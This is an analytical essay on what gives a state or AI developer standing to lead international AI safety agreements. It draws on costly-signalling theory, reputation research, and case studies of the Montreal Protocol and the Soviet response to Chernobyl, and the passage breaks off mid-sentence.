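# What gives a country or developer the standing to lead international AI safety agreements

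## What standing to lead consists of, and how others judge it

An international AI safety agreement is a set of rules for building and using advanced AI systems that governments or companies in several countries jointly accept. The rules might require outside testers to examine a new model before its release, or require a country to warn the others after an accident. No world authority can impose such rules, so some country or company has to draft them, persuade others to join and, usually, comply first. Whether others accept it in that role depends on more than its technical strength.

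At the United Nations in September 2026, more than 20 national leaders backed a call by Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and Alexander Stubb of Finland for international controls on the most capable AI models, The Irish Times reported. The leading *frontier developers*, the companies that train those models, are based in the United States. President Donald Trump told the UN that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". He also told reporters he did not want closer cooperation with China on AI "because we're leading by a lot".

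Trump meant leading in technology, which is different from leading an agreement. Norway and Finland, neither of which has a leading AI developer, came closer to leading an agreement that week than the United States did. It is hard to say how close they came, because a government can sign a text it likes without accepting its drafters as leaders of a negotiation, and China did not sign.

*Standing* is other parties' acceptance that an actor may propose the terms of an agreement and lead the talks on it. *Credibility* is their belief that the actor will do what it says and that its reports are true. *Bargaining power* is the ability to change what others gain or lose by joining, through markets, technology, money or threats. The United States has a great deal of it in AI, and can use it to block an agreement as easily as to build one. *Convening power* is the ability to bring rivals into the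 same talks and have them accept the host's agenda, as France did when it hosted the 2015 climate conference in Paris.

An actor often has some components of standing without the others. A government may believe a rival's threats and still refuse to let that rival draft a treaty. A small country may run an excellent summit but have nothing to offer those who stay away, or to withhold from them. An actor's *domestic record* (its rules at home on the risk in question, its incidents, and how it disclosed and corrected them) bears most directly on credibility, because outsiders have little else to examine before an agreement exists.

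### Kinds of leadership

Since the early 1990s, political scientists have argued about what leadership consists of, mostly with environmental treaties in mind. Oran Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, separated three forms of leadership in the bargaining that creates international institutions. Structural leadership turns material power into leverage. Entrepreneurial leadership uses diplomatic skill to frame the issue, find a deal and build a coalition behind it. Intellectual leadership supplies the ideas that the deal rests on. Young also considered charisma and saw no evidence that it mattered much in this kind of bargaining. Arild Underdal (1994) and Raino Malnes (1995) added *leading by example*, which means taking on an obligation before asking others to accept it. A country that regulates strictly at home but doesn't want others to follow isn't leading, even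 if it is ahead of everyone else.

*The UN climate change negotiations and the role of the United States* (Parker and Karlsson, 2018) describes all four kinds of leadership in American climate diplomacy between 2009 and 2015. The United States used its money to provide structural leadership in 2014, when it pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries. The pledge helped the fund reach its $10 billion goal before the Paris conference. The United States showed entrepreneurial leadership in November 2014, when it and China jointly announced their emission goals to draw other countries in. Its intellectual contribution was pledge and review, under which each country chooses its own target and reports on it openly, instead of having a binding target set from above. It led by example in August 2015, four months before Paris, when President Barack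 Obama announced a plan to cut power-plant emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030.

Parker and Karlsson treat recognition by potential followers as the test of leadership, since nobody can lead without followers. They surveyed participants at eight UN climate summits from 2008 to 2015 and found that recognition of the United States fluctuated, peaking at Copenhagen in 2009 and at Paris, and that the European Union and China competed with it throughout. Scholars disagree about whether a leader must also be unselfish. Malnes thought a leader should look beyond its own interests, while Underdal counted self-interested guidance as leadership too. In practice the two views differ less than they seem to, because few will follow a proposal that doesn't benefit them.

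The example the United States set at Copenhagen was weaker than the later one. It offered to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020, while the European Union had promised a larger cut, measured against 1990. The American target also probably needed laws that Congress was unlikely to pass, so even delegations that admired the target could doubt that the United States would meet it.

### Four kinds of costly signal

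Anyone who would gain from being believed has a reason to say the right thing, whether or not it is true. The standard answer to this problem in international relations is the *costly signal*, an act or pledge that an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) argues that a signal's credibility depends on how much a dishonest sender would lose, on balance, by sending it. A signal can therefore be persuasive even if an honest government loses nothing by sending it.

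James Fearon described two costly signals in 1997, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that they differ in whether the cost falls now or later and whether it depends on what the sender does next, which gives four possible combinations. A 2023 report by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, looked for AI examples of each combination.

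| Signal | When the cost falls | Does later conduct change it? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a promise-breaker pays | Public commitments to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testbeds and other test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or in a stream | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for the AI chips in data centers |
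| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: a promise-keeper recovers some of it | Investments in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

Tying hands relies on what the literature calls audience costs, the punishment that voters at home or governments abroad impose on a leader who breaks a public promise. A leader who keeps the promise faces no punishment, so the method works only if the audience would object to a breach. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, doubt that American voters would punish their government for breaking its word to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to profit.

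A sunk cost doesn't change the spender's incentives, because the money is gone whatever the spender does next. It is useful only as evidence of the spender's interests. A government with no interest in safety testing, for example, is unlikely to have paid for a test center.

To illustrate installment costs, Quek imagines a country building a nuclear base on an ally's soil to show that it will defend that ally. Construction is a sunk cost. Running the base, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year for a NATO site, is an installment cost. Because the country can stop paying this cost, the signal may need support from a tied hand, such as a public promise to keep the base running. The closest equivalent for an AI company is probably an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor whom the developer gives access to its systems similar to an employee's. The burden on the developer is continuing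 exposure more than expense, and the developer can end the arrangement when the findings become awkward.

Reducible costs are the least familiar kind. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters before a war it threatens to fight. The shelters cost money now, but offset some of that cost if the war comes by saving lives and limiting losses. Patell and Guest adapt the idea to promises of restraint: a state would place assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its promise. CSET's example of interpretable models presumably works in a similar way, because a developer that invests in them wastes part of the investment if it later refuses scrutiny.

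Few signals fit only one category, as Quek concedes. CSET classifies licensing rules for AI algorithms as sunk costs, but a licensing office also needs a budget every year, and a minister who closed it would have to explain why. The four categories are most useful for identifying what would hurt an insincere actor, and when. In Quek's experiments, only reducible costs made a signal more believable when the sums were small, so the categories don't all require the same outlay.

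### How far a signal should move an observer

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a state is sincere about an AI safety agreement, meaning it would keep the rules even if nobody were watching. The state then opens its AI laboratories to foreign inspectors, which the observer thinks 90% of sincere states and 30% of insincere ones would do.

Among 100 states like this one, 40 would be sincere and 60 would not. Of these, 36 sincere states and 18 insincere ones would open their laboratories. Sincere states would therefore make up 36 of the 54 that open their laboratories, or 67%. An observer who sees this state open its laboratories should raise their estimate of the probability that it is sincere from 40% to 67%.

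Now suppose the state only issues a statement in favor of safety, which 95% of sincere states and 90% of insincere ones would issue. Then 38 sincere states and 54 insincere ones would issue it, so the chance that the state is sincere is 38 out of 92, or 41%, barely above the 40% the observer started with.

This is Bayes' rule, and in terms of odds it reads:

odds after the signal = odds before × (chance that a sincere state sends it ÷ chance that an insincere state sends it)

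The odds that the state is sincere start at 2 to 3. Opening the laboratories multiplies them by 3, which gives 2 to 1, while the statement multiplies the starting odds by only 1.06. Neither calculation uses the burden of the act directly. It matters only because it deters insincere states from taking the act.

The same figures also apply when a state declines to act. Only 4 sincere states refuse to open their laboratories, compared with 42 insincere ones, so after a refusal the observer's estimate of the probability that the state is sincere falls to 9%. Two sincere states and 6 insincere ones decline to issue even a statement of good intentions, which puts the estimate at 25%. Issuing a statement barely raises the observer's confidence, but withholding one lowers it considerably, which may be why nearly every government and AI company has one.

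Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses signaling games to reach much the same conclusion about AI companies. A declaration of ethical principles signals ethical intent only if the companies that make such declarations reliably behave ethically. Rosenstock asks how easily a company could send a given signal without doing what it stands for, and warns that signals become less reliable over time. Once regulators or customers start to reward a particular audit or score, companies learn to produce the score. In the example above, if insincere states learned to stage inspections and 70% of them opened their laboratories instead of 30%, the observer would end up 46% confident that a state opening its laboratories was sincere. A signal expensive enough to resist faking may also be too expensive for any company to send while its competitors send nothing.

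Sincere actors may also hold back, for example because foreign inspectors can steal secrets from honest laboratories as well as dishonest ones. Yoder argues that this problem is typical of reassurance, where the available signals often leave the sender more exposed, whereas a government that wants to look tough can usually find a signal that hurts only weak senders. If fear of theft kept half of sincere states from opening their laboratories, while 30% of insincere states still opened theirs, seeing a state do so would raise an observer's confidence in its sincerity only to 53%.

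### Whether past conduct counts

The starting figure of 40% matters as much as the signal. After the laboratories open, an observer who starts at 70% ends at 88%, while one who starts at 20% ends at 43% and still thinks the state is probably insincere. The obvious source for the starting figure is the state's past conduct, but scholars of international relations have disagreed for decades about whether governments use past conduct this way.

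One view is that a country's past actions affect how others judge its later ones. The best-known Cold War version is in Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), which holds that a country's reputation for action is one of the few things worth fighting over. Patell and Guest apply this idea to promises and describe two ways a record of restraint could help. Observers may be readier to believe someone who has held back before. Or, without judging a country's character, they may treat its reputation as collateral, reasoning that a country that values its good name would not sacrifice it by breaking this promise.

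Jonathan Mercer argued against this view in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), using evidence from crises before the First World War. He claimed that people attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they like to circumstances. When an adversary stands firm, we conclude that it is resolute, but when it backs down, we conclude that it had no choice. An adversary can therefore hardly earn a reputation for weakness, however often it backs down. Mercer was writing about threats, but if the pattern holds for promises too, anyone hoping to lead a safety agreement among rivals would be at a disadvantage, because the rivals would attribute kept promises to circumstances and broken ones to character.

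Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that in a serious crisis, leaders look at the other side's present interests and capabilities and pay little attention to its history. Press drew on German assessments of Britain and France before the Second World War, and on the Berlin and Cuban crises. Over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines and let them pass, but Western officials kept taking Soviet threats seriously because Soviet military power was growing.

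Less of this transfers to AI safety than it might seem. Mercer and Press studied whether states would fight, and a government can at least count another's divisions and missiles. An observer of a safety agreement wants to know whether a state or company will report an accident that it could hide. Its interest in reporting is hard to see from outside, and its capability to report depends on a working inspectorate and laboratories that notice their own failures. A domestic record is among the better evidence for both interest and capability, so even an observer who reasoned exactly as Press describes would consult it, though mainly for recent years.

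George Downs and Michael Jones raised a different objection in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002). They argue that a state has several reputations, because the burdens of compliance have different sources in different fields. A country may honor its trade agreements scrupulously and neglect its environmental ones, and its partners know this and adjust their expectations for each field. On their account, a breach mainly damages expectations about agreements whose burdens have a similar source and which the state values no more than the one it broke.

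A government's handling of an epidemic might affect its standing on AI, even though the two fields involve different ministries, experts and industries. Downs and Jones's criterion is whether the burdens of compliance have the same source. The main burdens of reporting an outbreak promptly are embarrassment, lost trade and trouble for the officials responsible, and much the same things make a government or company reluctant to report an AI accident. By that criterion, concealing an outbreak might damage a government's standing on AI, whereas a shortage of hospital beds would not.

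Observers also have to guess what an act is about. Yoder notes that a state with hostile aims will present its uncooperative acts as concerning minor issues, and its cooperative ones as concerning issues that matter to the other side. A country that is behind in AI and proposes limits on the strongest models may be worried about safety or may want time to catch up, and the proposal would look the same either way.

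The dispute matters in practice for *trust repair*, the steps by which an actor becomes believed again after a failure. If reputation carries forward, repair takes a long run of kept promises. If Press is right, a new inspectorate with real powers should restore more trust, and sooner, than kept promises would. If Downs and Jones are right, good conduct in another field will do little to restore trust.

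### When power shifts or governments change

Patell and Guest consider a deliberately hard case, in which the United States is about to acquire AI so powerful that it could threaten the survival of other countries. Rivals who feared this might attack first, so they ask whether the United States could convince those rivals beforehand that it would hold back. A safety agreement is unlikely to require a promise that large, but the extreme case makes two weaknesses of signals easy to see.

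The first is the power-shift problem. Observers can learn from a signal sent today how a state behaves under today's constraints, but they need to know how it will behave once those constraints are gone. Similarly, a financial forfeit that looks enormous now may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. Sunk costs fail outright as signals here. An aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained one does, because it means to dominate the others later, so it will accept any sunk cost that the restrained state accepts. In the laboratory example, 90% of insincere states would now open their doors, the same share as sincere states, and the observer's estimate would stay at 40%. Audience costs shrink too, because foreign governments can punish a broken promise only if the state that broke it still needs something from them.

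Yoder points out that a rising state's promises become less credible as it grows stronger, while its threats become more credible because it is more willing to fight. It may therefore become harder for American promises to reassure anyone as the American lead in AI grows.

The second weakness, the type-shift problem, is that a state's type can change. The usual models of signaling assume that a state is permanently either restrained or aggressive, and that its signal reveals which. But governments lose elections, and leaders who stay in office change their minds, perhaps most of all when dominance comes within reach. American climate policy changed with the president: Bill Clinton's administration negotiated and signed the Kyoto Protocol, George W. Bush's pulled out of it in 2001, and Obama's sought to lead. If there is a 30% chance that the next government will be of the opposite type, an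 observer who is 67% sure that the present government is restrained should be only 57% sure that the next one will be. Even an observer who is certain about the present government should be only 70% sure about the next.

Reassurance is still possible despite these problems. Rivals may doubt that such powerful AI is possible, that the United States would get it first, or that the United States would want to use it against them, and Patell and Guest argue that each doubt lowers the reassurance needed. The reassurance also doesn't have to last forever if the rivals expect to catch up. Regular diplomacy helps with type shifts, since each round of talks gives new evidence about whoever is then in charge. Escrow helps with power shifts if the assets are large enough, which they may not be.

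The most ambitious remedy is to remove the option, for example by building AI systems that lack the dangerous capability or reliably refuse to use it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would believe the guarantee only with *verification*, meaning checks by outsiders that an actor is doing what it promised. The outsiders would have to confirm that the known systems have the promised limits and that no other highly capable systems exist. To rule out a secret data center, they might have to track large amounts of computing hardware across the country.

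## The United States and the ozone treaty: a ban at home before a treaty abroad

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that harm the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that screens out dangerous ultraviolet light. The United States had banned the most familiar use of those chemicals nine years earlier, and it later pressed other governments for the treaty. *The Foreign Service Journal* (2010) counts that early action among the reasons the protocol succeeded. However, the order of events and the money at stake suggest that leading by example contributed less to that success than this implies, and in a less obvious way.

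### The spray-can ban

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying ozone. CFCs are nontoxic and don't burn, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans. They are also so stable that they drift intact to the upper atmosphere, where radiation breaks them up and releases chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

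American consumers reacted before their government did. Spray cans accounted for over half of the country's CFC use, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Releases from American sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). In March 1978, the EPA and two other agencies banned nearly all the remaining uses, exempting some medical and aircraft-maintenance sprays. The ban cut the use of CFCs in sprays by about 95% and total American consumption by nearly half, according to the *Federal Register* (1993), the US government's official journal. Those figures probably include cuts that companies had already made.

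American production fell by less, from 737 million pounds in 1975 (Train, 1976, *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*) to about 551 million in 1979, a drop of a quarter. Worldwide, the gain didn't last. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, gives figures for the two main CFCs from companies that reported to an American trade association: 813,000 metric tons in 1974, under 600,000 in 1982 and 806,000 in 1987. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had offset the savings from spray cans. A 2011 summary of Edward Parson's chapter *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (1993) dates the recovery earlier, to 1984, perhaps because output of other CFCs had never stopped growing.

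American officials began asking other countries to restrict CFC sprays before the United States had banned them itself. In October 1976 Russell Train, who headed the EPA, urged the other members of NATO to join the United States in phasing out nonessential sprays. In April 1980 Barbara Blum, the EPA's deputy head, told governments meeting in Oslo that the United States had phased out CFC sprays and would now propose holding all its CFC production at the 1979 level (Blum 1980, *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*). She then called for "rapid, parallel actions" by every producing country. Because of the ban, Blum could ask for a step that the United States had already taken and present the production cap as the next one.

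Sweden and Norway had already banned CFC sprays, and Canada was about to. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, did much less. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1979) asked member states to cut CFC use in sprays to 30% below the 1976 level by the end of 1981 and to stop adding production capacity. Member governments adopted these measures in March 1980, but factories running below capacity could still raise their output.

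The American cap never took effect. Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, had little interest in regulating CFCs further, and the scientific case seemed to be weakening. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its prediction of ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%. The existing ban was still in force, but the administration did not want a treaty to match it. After Reagan's election the United States rejected a plan for international controls from Canada and the Nordic countries, according to *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*, a University of Oregon timeline.

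### From Vienna to Montreal

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share research on the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. That year British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen about 40% since the 1960s. By 1986 the United States was pressing for strong controls, and formal talks on a protocol opened that December.

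Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told a Senate committee that the European Community had been the main opponent of controls, and accused it of relying on claims from a few chemical companies (Benedick, 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). His team once came across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. The American delegation had a rule never to exaggerate the science, so that opponents would have nothing easy to attack.

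Benedick was a party to the dispute, and a colleague remembered it differently. Robert Reinstein, who handled trade questions for the same delegation, said in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) that he thought Benedick took European resistance too personally. In Reinstein's view, the talks had become "a quasi-trade negotiation" between governments whose companies were ready to sell substitutes for CFCs and governments whose companies were not.

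Europeans had reasons to suspect a commercial motive behind American support for a treaty. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the 1978 ban, while European producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans. A treaty that extended the ban to Europe would remove that advantage. European companies also suspected that DuPont, the American firm that led the world in CFC production, had made a breakthrough in substitutes. Because of the ban, American negotiators could answer any charge of hypocrisy, but their industry also had a commercial motive for wanting the treaty.

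The sharpest disagreement was over what to limit. The Community wanted to limit only production, while the United States wanted to limit each country's consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports. Reinstein objected that Europe exported about 40% of its output (McDonald's figures for the two main CFCs suggest 30%), so under a production limit European producers could meet tighter limits by exporting less, and would control the world market. Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission agreed that the only solution was to limit both. Neither was authorized to offer this, so they got a Swedish negotiator to propose it. The Community accepted fairly easily, but Reinstein had to push the compromise through in Washington over the EPA's objections.

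The EPA wanted a stricter treaty, while others in the administration opposed any strong treaty. Late in the negotiations, these opponents tried to reverse the American position and have Benedick dismissed, arguing among other things that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed the idea, and Reagan personally reaffirmed support for strong controls. Even so, on September 10, 1987, less than a week before the signing, the *Los Angeles Times* (1987) reported a new American demand. The draft let countries with 40% of world CFC production keep the treaty from taking effect, and the administration wanted to lower that threshold to 10%. Foreign delegates who respected the American record on spray cans could still wonder whether Washington would go through with the treaty.

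Twenty-four countries and the Community signed on September 16. They agreed to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut both by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years. The treaty needed ratification by 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption to take effect, which it did in January 1989.

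### What DuPont's support was worth

In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile it campaigned against regulation, and in the early 1980s it stopped funding its research on substitutes. In 1986 it supported international limits on the growth of CFCs. Falkner (2005) writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont single-handedly destroyed the industry's united front against such limits.

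Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the change largely to commercial interest. CFCs had become a marginally profitable commodity whose inflation-adjusted price had not risen in more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them. Customers wouldn't pay that much while CFCs were available, so the substitutes would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont's managers also thought strict American rules were coming, and preferred milder international rules that would bind their competitors too.

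DuPont described its motives differently. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the Northern Hemisphere, and within a week the company said it would stop making CFCs. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe don't dispute that DuPont followed the science closely, but they argue that its course had been clear since 1986. A manager at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), its British rival, also saw no great change in DuPont's position.

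DuPont's support was therefore weak evidence that it cared about the ozone layer, since a company that cared only about selling substitutes would have acted in much the same way. It was better evidence of what limits would cost. European governments had argued that alternatives didn't exist, were too expensive or weren't feasible, and that became harder to maintain once the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years. A developer knows more than any government about what compliance would involve, so its support can help an agreement even when its motives are selfish. But DuPont didn't gain the trust of its European rivals, who accepted the case for limits reluctantly, and only for limits that left room for some growth.

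### Did the example do the work?

Only a few countries followed the American ban between 1978 and 1985, so the example alone was not enough. Bohm, in *Controlling Refrigerant Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons*, thought other countries might follow because the ban seemed to have done little economic harm. But spray cans still accounted for 53% of the Community's consumption of the two main CFCs in 1986. The ban had been in force for years before the deadlock broke, so it can't explain the timing.

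New science explains the timing better. Benedick calls science the indispensable element and doesn't mention the aerosol ban. But he also says that the negotiators were working from unproven theories and that most scientists still regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly. Proof of wider ozone loss came six months after the signing. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the hole was more a political trigger than a scientific one, because a "hole" alarmed the public in a way that a declining trend had not. Parson credits the international scientific assessments with making it harder for governments to stall by inventing scientific disagreements.

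Trade measures probably did more than either to bring in countries that had no wish to lead. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Restrictions on products containing CFCs were to follow. Reinstein wanted to make sure that a country like South Korea could not stay out and capture the American refrigerator market with cheaper models. Parson found that the trade sanctions were decisive for some countries that joined, and also credits them with getting South Korea and Taiwan to comply vigorously while still outside the treaty. According to Reinstein, members never had to impose the sanctions.

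The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but he warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The American record may have helped a little with legitimacy, since a country can more easily defend a penalty for using a chemical that it has partly given up itself.

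The treaty's trade rules do less to explain why the European Community signed, because the Community helped draft them. The Community also faced pressure from the US Congress, where bills introduced in 1987 would have cut American CFC use unilaterally and restricted trade with countries that did not do the same. The size of the American market gave the United States this bargaining power, but it was limited because the Community made half of the reported world output of the two main CFCs in 1986 and the United States made less than a third.

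Europe could accept a cut as large as 50% mainly because substitutes were cheap. McDonald calculated that the Community could meet the target with relative ease just by giving up CFC sprays. The American example mattered because companies in the countries with bans had shown for years that sprays worked without CFCs. The treaty measured cuts from 1986 and gave the United States no credit for its 1978 ban, so American companies had to make their cuts in refrigeration, air conditioning and foam, where replacing CFCs was harder. I therefore think the American signature in Montreal was stronger evidence of commitment than the ban, which came after much of the demand for CFC sprays had already gone.

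The United States also stood to gain a great deal from the treaty. In 1988 the EPA estimated that uncontrolled CFCs and related chemicals would cause about 3.7 million additional skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075. It valued the reduction in cancers under various controls at $1.4 trillion to $3.5 trillion. Other countries joined even though they could see that American leaders were serving their own citizens.

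Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives to align. The ban contributed mostly to the incentives. It proved that one large use of CFCs was dispensable, and it gave American companies a reason to want their competitors under the same rules. It also meant that the United States had already acted when it asked Europe to restrict CFCs.

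American leadership on ozone didn't last. Falkner describes a near reversal of roles by the early 1990s, when most European governments wanted an early end to transitional substitutes that still did some damage to ozone. The two sides' positions followed the plans of their chemical companies, since DuPont was expanding production of those substitutes while ICI was moving away from them. Success in Montreal also earned the United States little goodwill elsewhere. Reinstein recalled that ill will between the American and European negotiators carried over into the climate talks, where Europe had the greener position and used it to make things difficult for the United States.

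### The comparison with AI

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to clear scientific consensus on the risks, identifiable alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that addressed who would bear the costs. It suggests that AI agreements could follow this example, with countries cooperating on safety research as they did on atmospheric science and compensating countries or companies that safety measures put at a disadvantage. The parties to the ozone treaty created a compensation fund for developing countries in 1990.

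Benedick's account suggests that the first condition is less demanding than it sounds. Governments signed in 1987 without proof of global ozone loss, but they shared a body of data, including an assessment by about 150 scientists of various nationalities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* identifies greater obstacles in AI itself, which it describes as moving faster than the problems of climate governance, with more diverse actors and more immediate competitive stakes. DuPont and its rivals, by contrast, had years to prepare substitutes before the first cuts took effect.

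## The Soviet Union after Chernobyl: concealment, disclosure and new treaties

The United States could point to its own ban when it asked other governments to restrict CFCs. The Soviet Union had no comparable record on nuclear safety in the spring of 1986. It had just caused the worst nuclear power accident in history and had not warned the countries downwind. Yet that September it signed two new treaties on nuclear accidents, and by then Western officials had publicly praised its candor.

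### From the explosion to Gorbachev's address

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday, April 26, during a test of its electrical equipment. The Energy Ministry's first report to the Politburo, the committee of party leaders that ran the country, was badly wrong. The ministry wrote that the fire was out, crews were cooling the core, and the nearby city of Pripyat did not need to be evacuated, according to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents. The government soon learned more and evacuated Pripyat on Sunday, but still told no other country.

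Fallout reached Sweden the same day. On Monday morning, a worker's shoes set off radiation detectors at the Forsmark nuclear plant. The managers suspected their own reactors and sent about 800 people away, according to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) reports that soon after noon, Swedish defense researchers analyzed an air filter from Stockholm and recognized the isotope mixture as the product of a reactor accident. The winds had come from the western Soviet Union, and by about 1 p.m. the researchers had a list of candidate sites that included Chernobyl.

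The Politburo met on April 28, 1986, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, said it should issue a statement without delay. Anatoly Dobrynin, until recently the ambassador in Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion anyway, according to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986). But the CIA first heard of the accident from Sweden, according to Savranskaya's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2020). Sweden spent a full day demanding information before Moscow released a 44-word statement that evening, according to Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*. The statement, which came almost three days after the explosion, acknowledged an accident and a damaged reactor.

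Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until May 14, when he gave a televised address. He accused Western governments and media of using the accident to smear the Soviet Union, and proposed an international system for prompt warning of nuclear accidents.

### What the delay cost

Most of the harm to other countries came from the fallout itself, and an earlier warning would not have prevented it. Reindeer herding, the main livelihood of Sweden's Sami people, suffered most. Reindeer in the worst-hit areas often had more than 30 times the permitted level of radioactive cesium, which stays in the environment for decades.

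A warning on Saturday would have given Sweden about a day to prepare and spared it the alarm at Forsmark. It would also have avoided a search in which fighter jets sampled the air over the Baltic, partly to rule out a crashed nuclear-powered satellite. Time matters most for radioactive iodine, which reaches people quickly through milk but loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Sweden kept cows indoors where the grass was too contaminated, and even high readings in its dairy milk were about a tenth of the iodine limit. It had good instruments, and its grazing season had barely begun. Parts of the Soviet Union fared worse. The party leader of Belarus, directly downwind, told the Politburo in July that his republic had not received the early radiation reports.

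The delay also damaged Soviet credibility. The first official death toll, two, was correct for the first day. American intelligence analysts called it "preposterous" because they had caught the Soviet government hiding the accident and no longer believed what it said.

Other governments still had reasons to let the Soviet Union recover. On May 5 the leaders of seven industrialized countries offered help and asked for an account of the causes so they could avoid a similar accident. Jack Matlock, a White House adviser, called the Soviet response a "PR fiasco" but warned against exploiting it too heavily, partly because that might corner Gorbachev in arms-control talks.

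### The Vienna meeting

On May 9, while Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was visiting Moscow, the Soviet government agreed to give the agency information about the accident. In the last week of August, more than 500 experts from 62 countries met in Vienna to hear it, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). Valery Legasov, a senior scientist at the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow, led the Soviet delegation, which brought a 382-page report.

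The delegation explained that Chernobyl's reactor type, the RBMK, could accelerate its own chain reaction. The cooling water also absorbed some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction accelerated and boiled more water. This effect, called a positive void coefficient, was strongest at low power. The operators had let the power fall far below the level planned for the test, pulled out nearly all the control rods and switched off an automatic shutdown. By Soviet calculations, the power then rose to 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds.

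Besides giving the technical account, Legasov admitted that the designers should have guarded against such a chain of operator actions, and that Moscow had at first heard that the operators had the reactor under control, when it had already been destroyed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain* reported that his frankness impressed Western experts. Richard Kennedy, who led the American delegation, said that it had "heard more than we probably expected", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl 'Not Possible,' Soviets Assert*. But TIME's *We Are Still Not Satisfied* reported "doubts and mistrust" among some Western experts.

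The Soviet account also suited many of its listeners, because Western nuclear industries had to persuade frightened publics that the same thing could not happen at home. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that the industries' spokesmen stressed the peculiarities of the RBMK and endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. Harold Denton, a senior American regulator, told reporters in Vienna that he saw little in the accident relevant to American reactors. The warm reception is therefore weaker evidence of restored trust than it seems.

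### The two conventions

On September 26, four weeks after the meeting, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions. One concerned early notification of accidents. The other set up a procedure for requesting and offering emergency help, but did not oblige any country to provide it.

Legasov's performance can't have produced these treaties. Blix told the meeting on its first morning that the IAEA had already drawn up the schemes for adoption in September (Gittus, 1986, *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*). The idea wasn't only Gorbachev's either, since the seven leaders had called for stronger IAEA guidelines on sharing information nine days before he proposed a warning system. Other governments accepted the Soviet Union as a negotiating party, but the IAEA had the power to convene the negotiations.

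The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to report an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's radiological safety. The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the size and makeup of the release, the weather, its radiation measurements and the protective measures it has taken.

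The convention would plainly have covered Chernobyl, but it leaves out a good deal:

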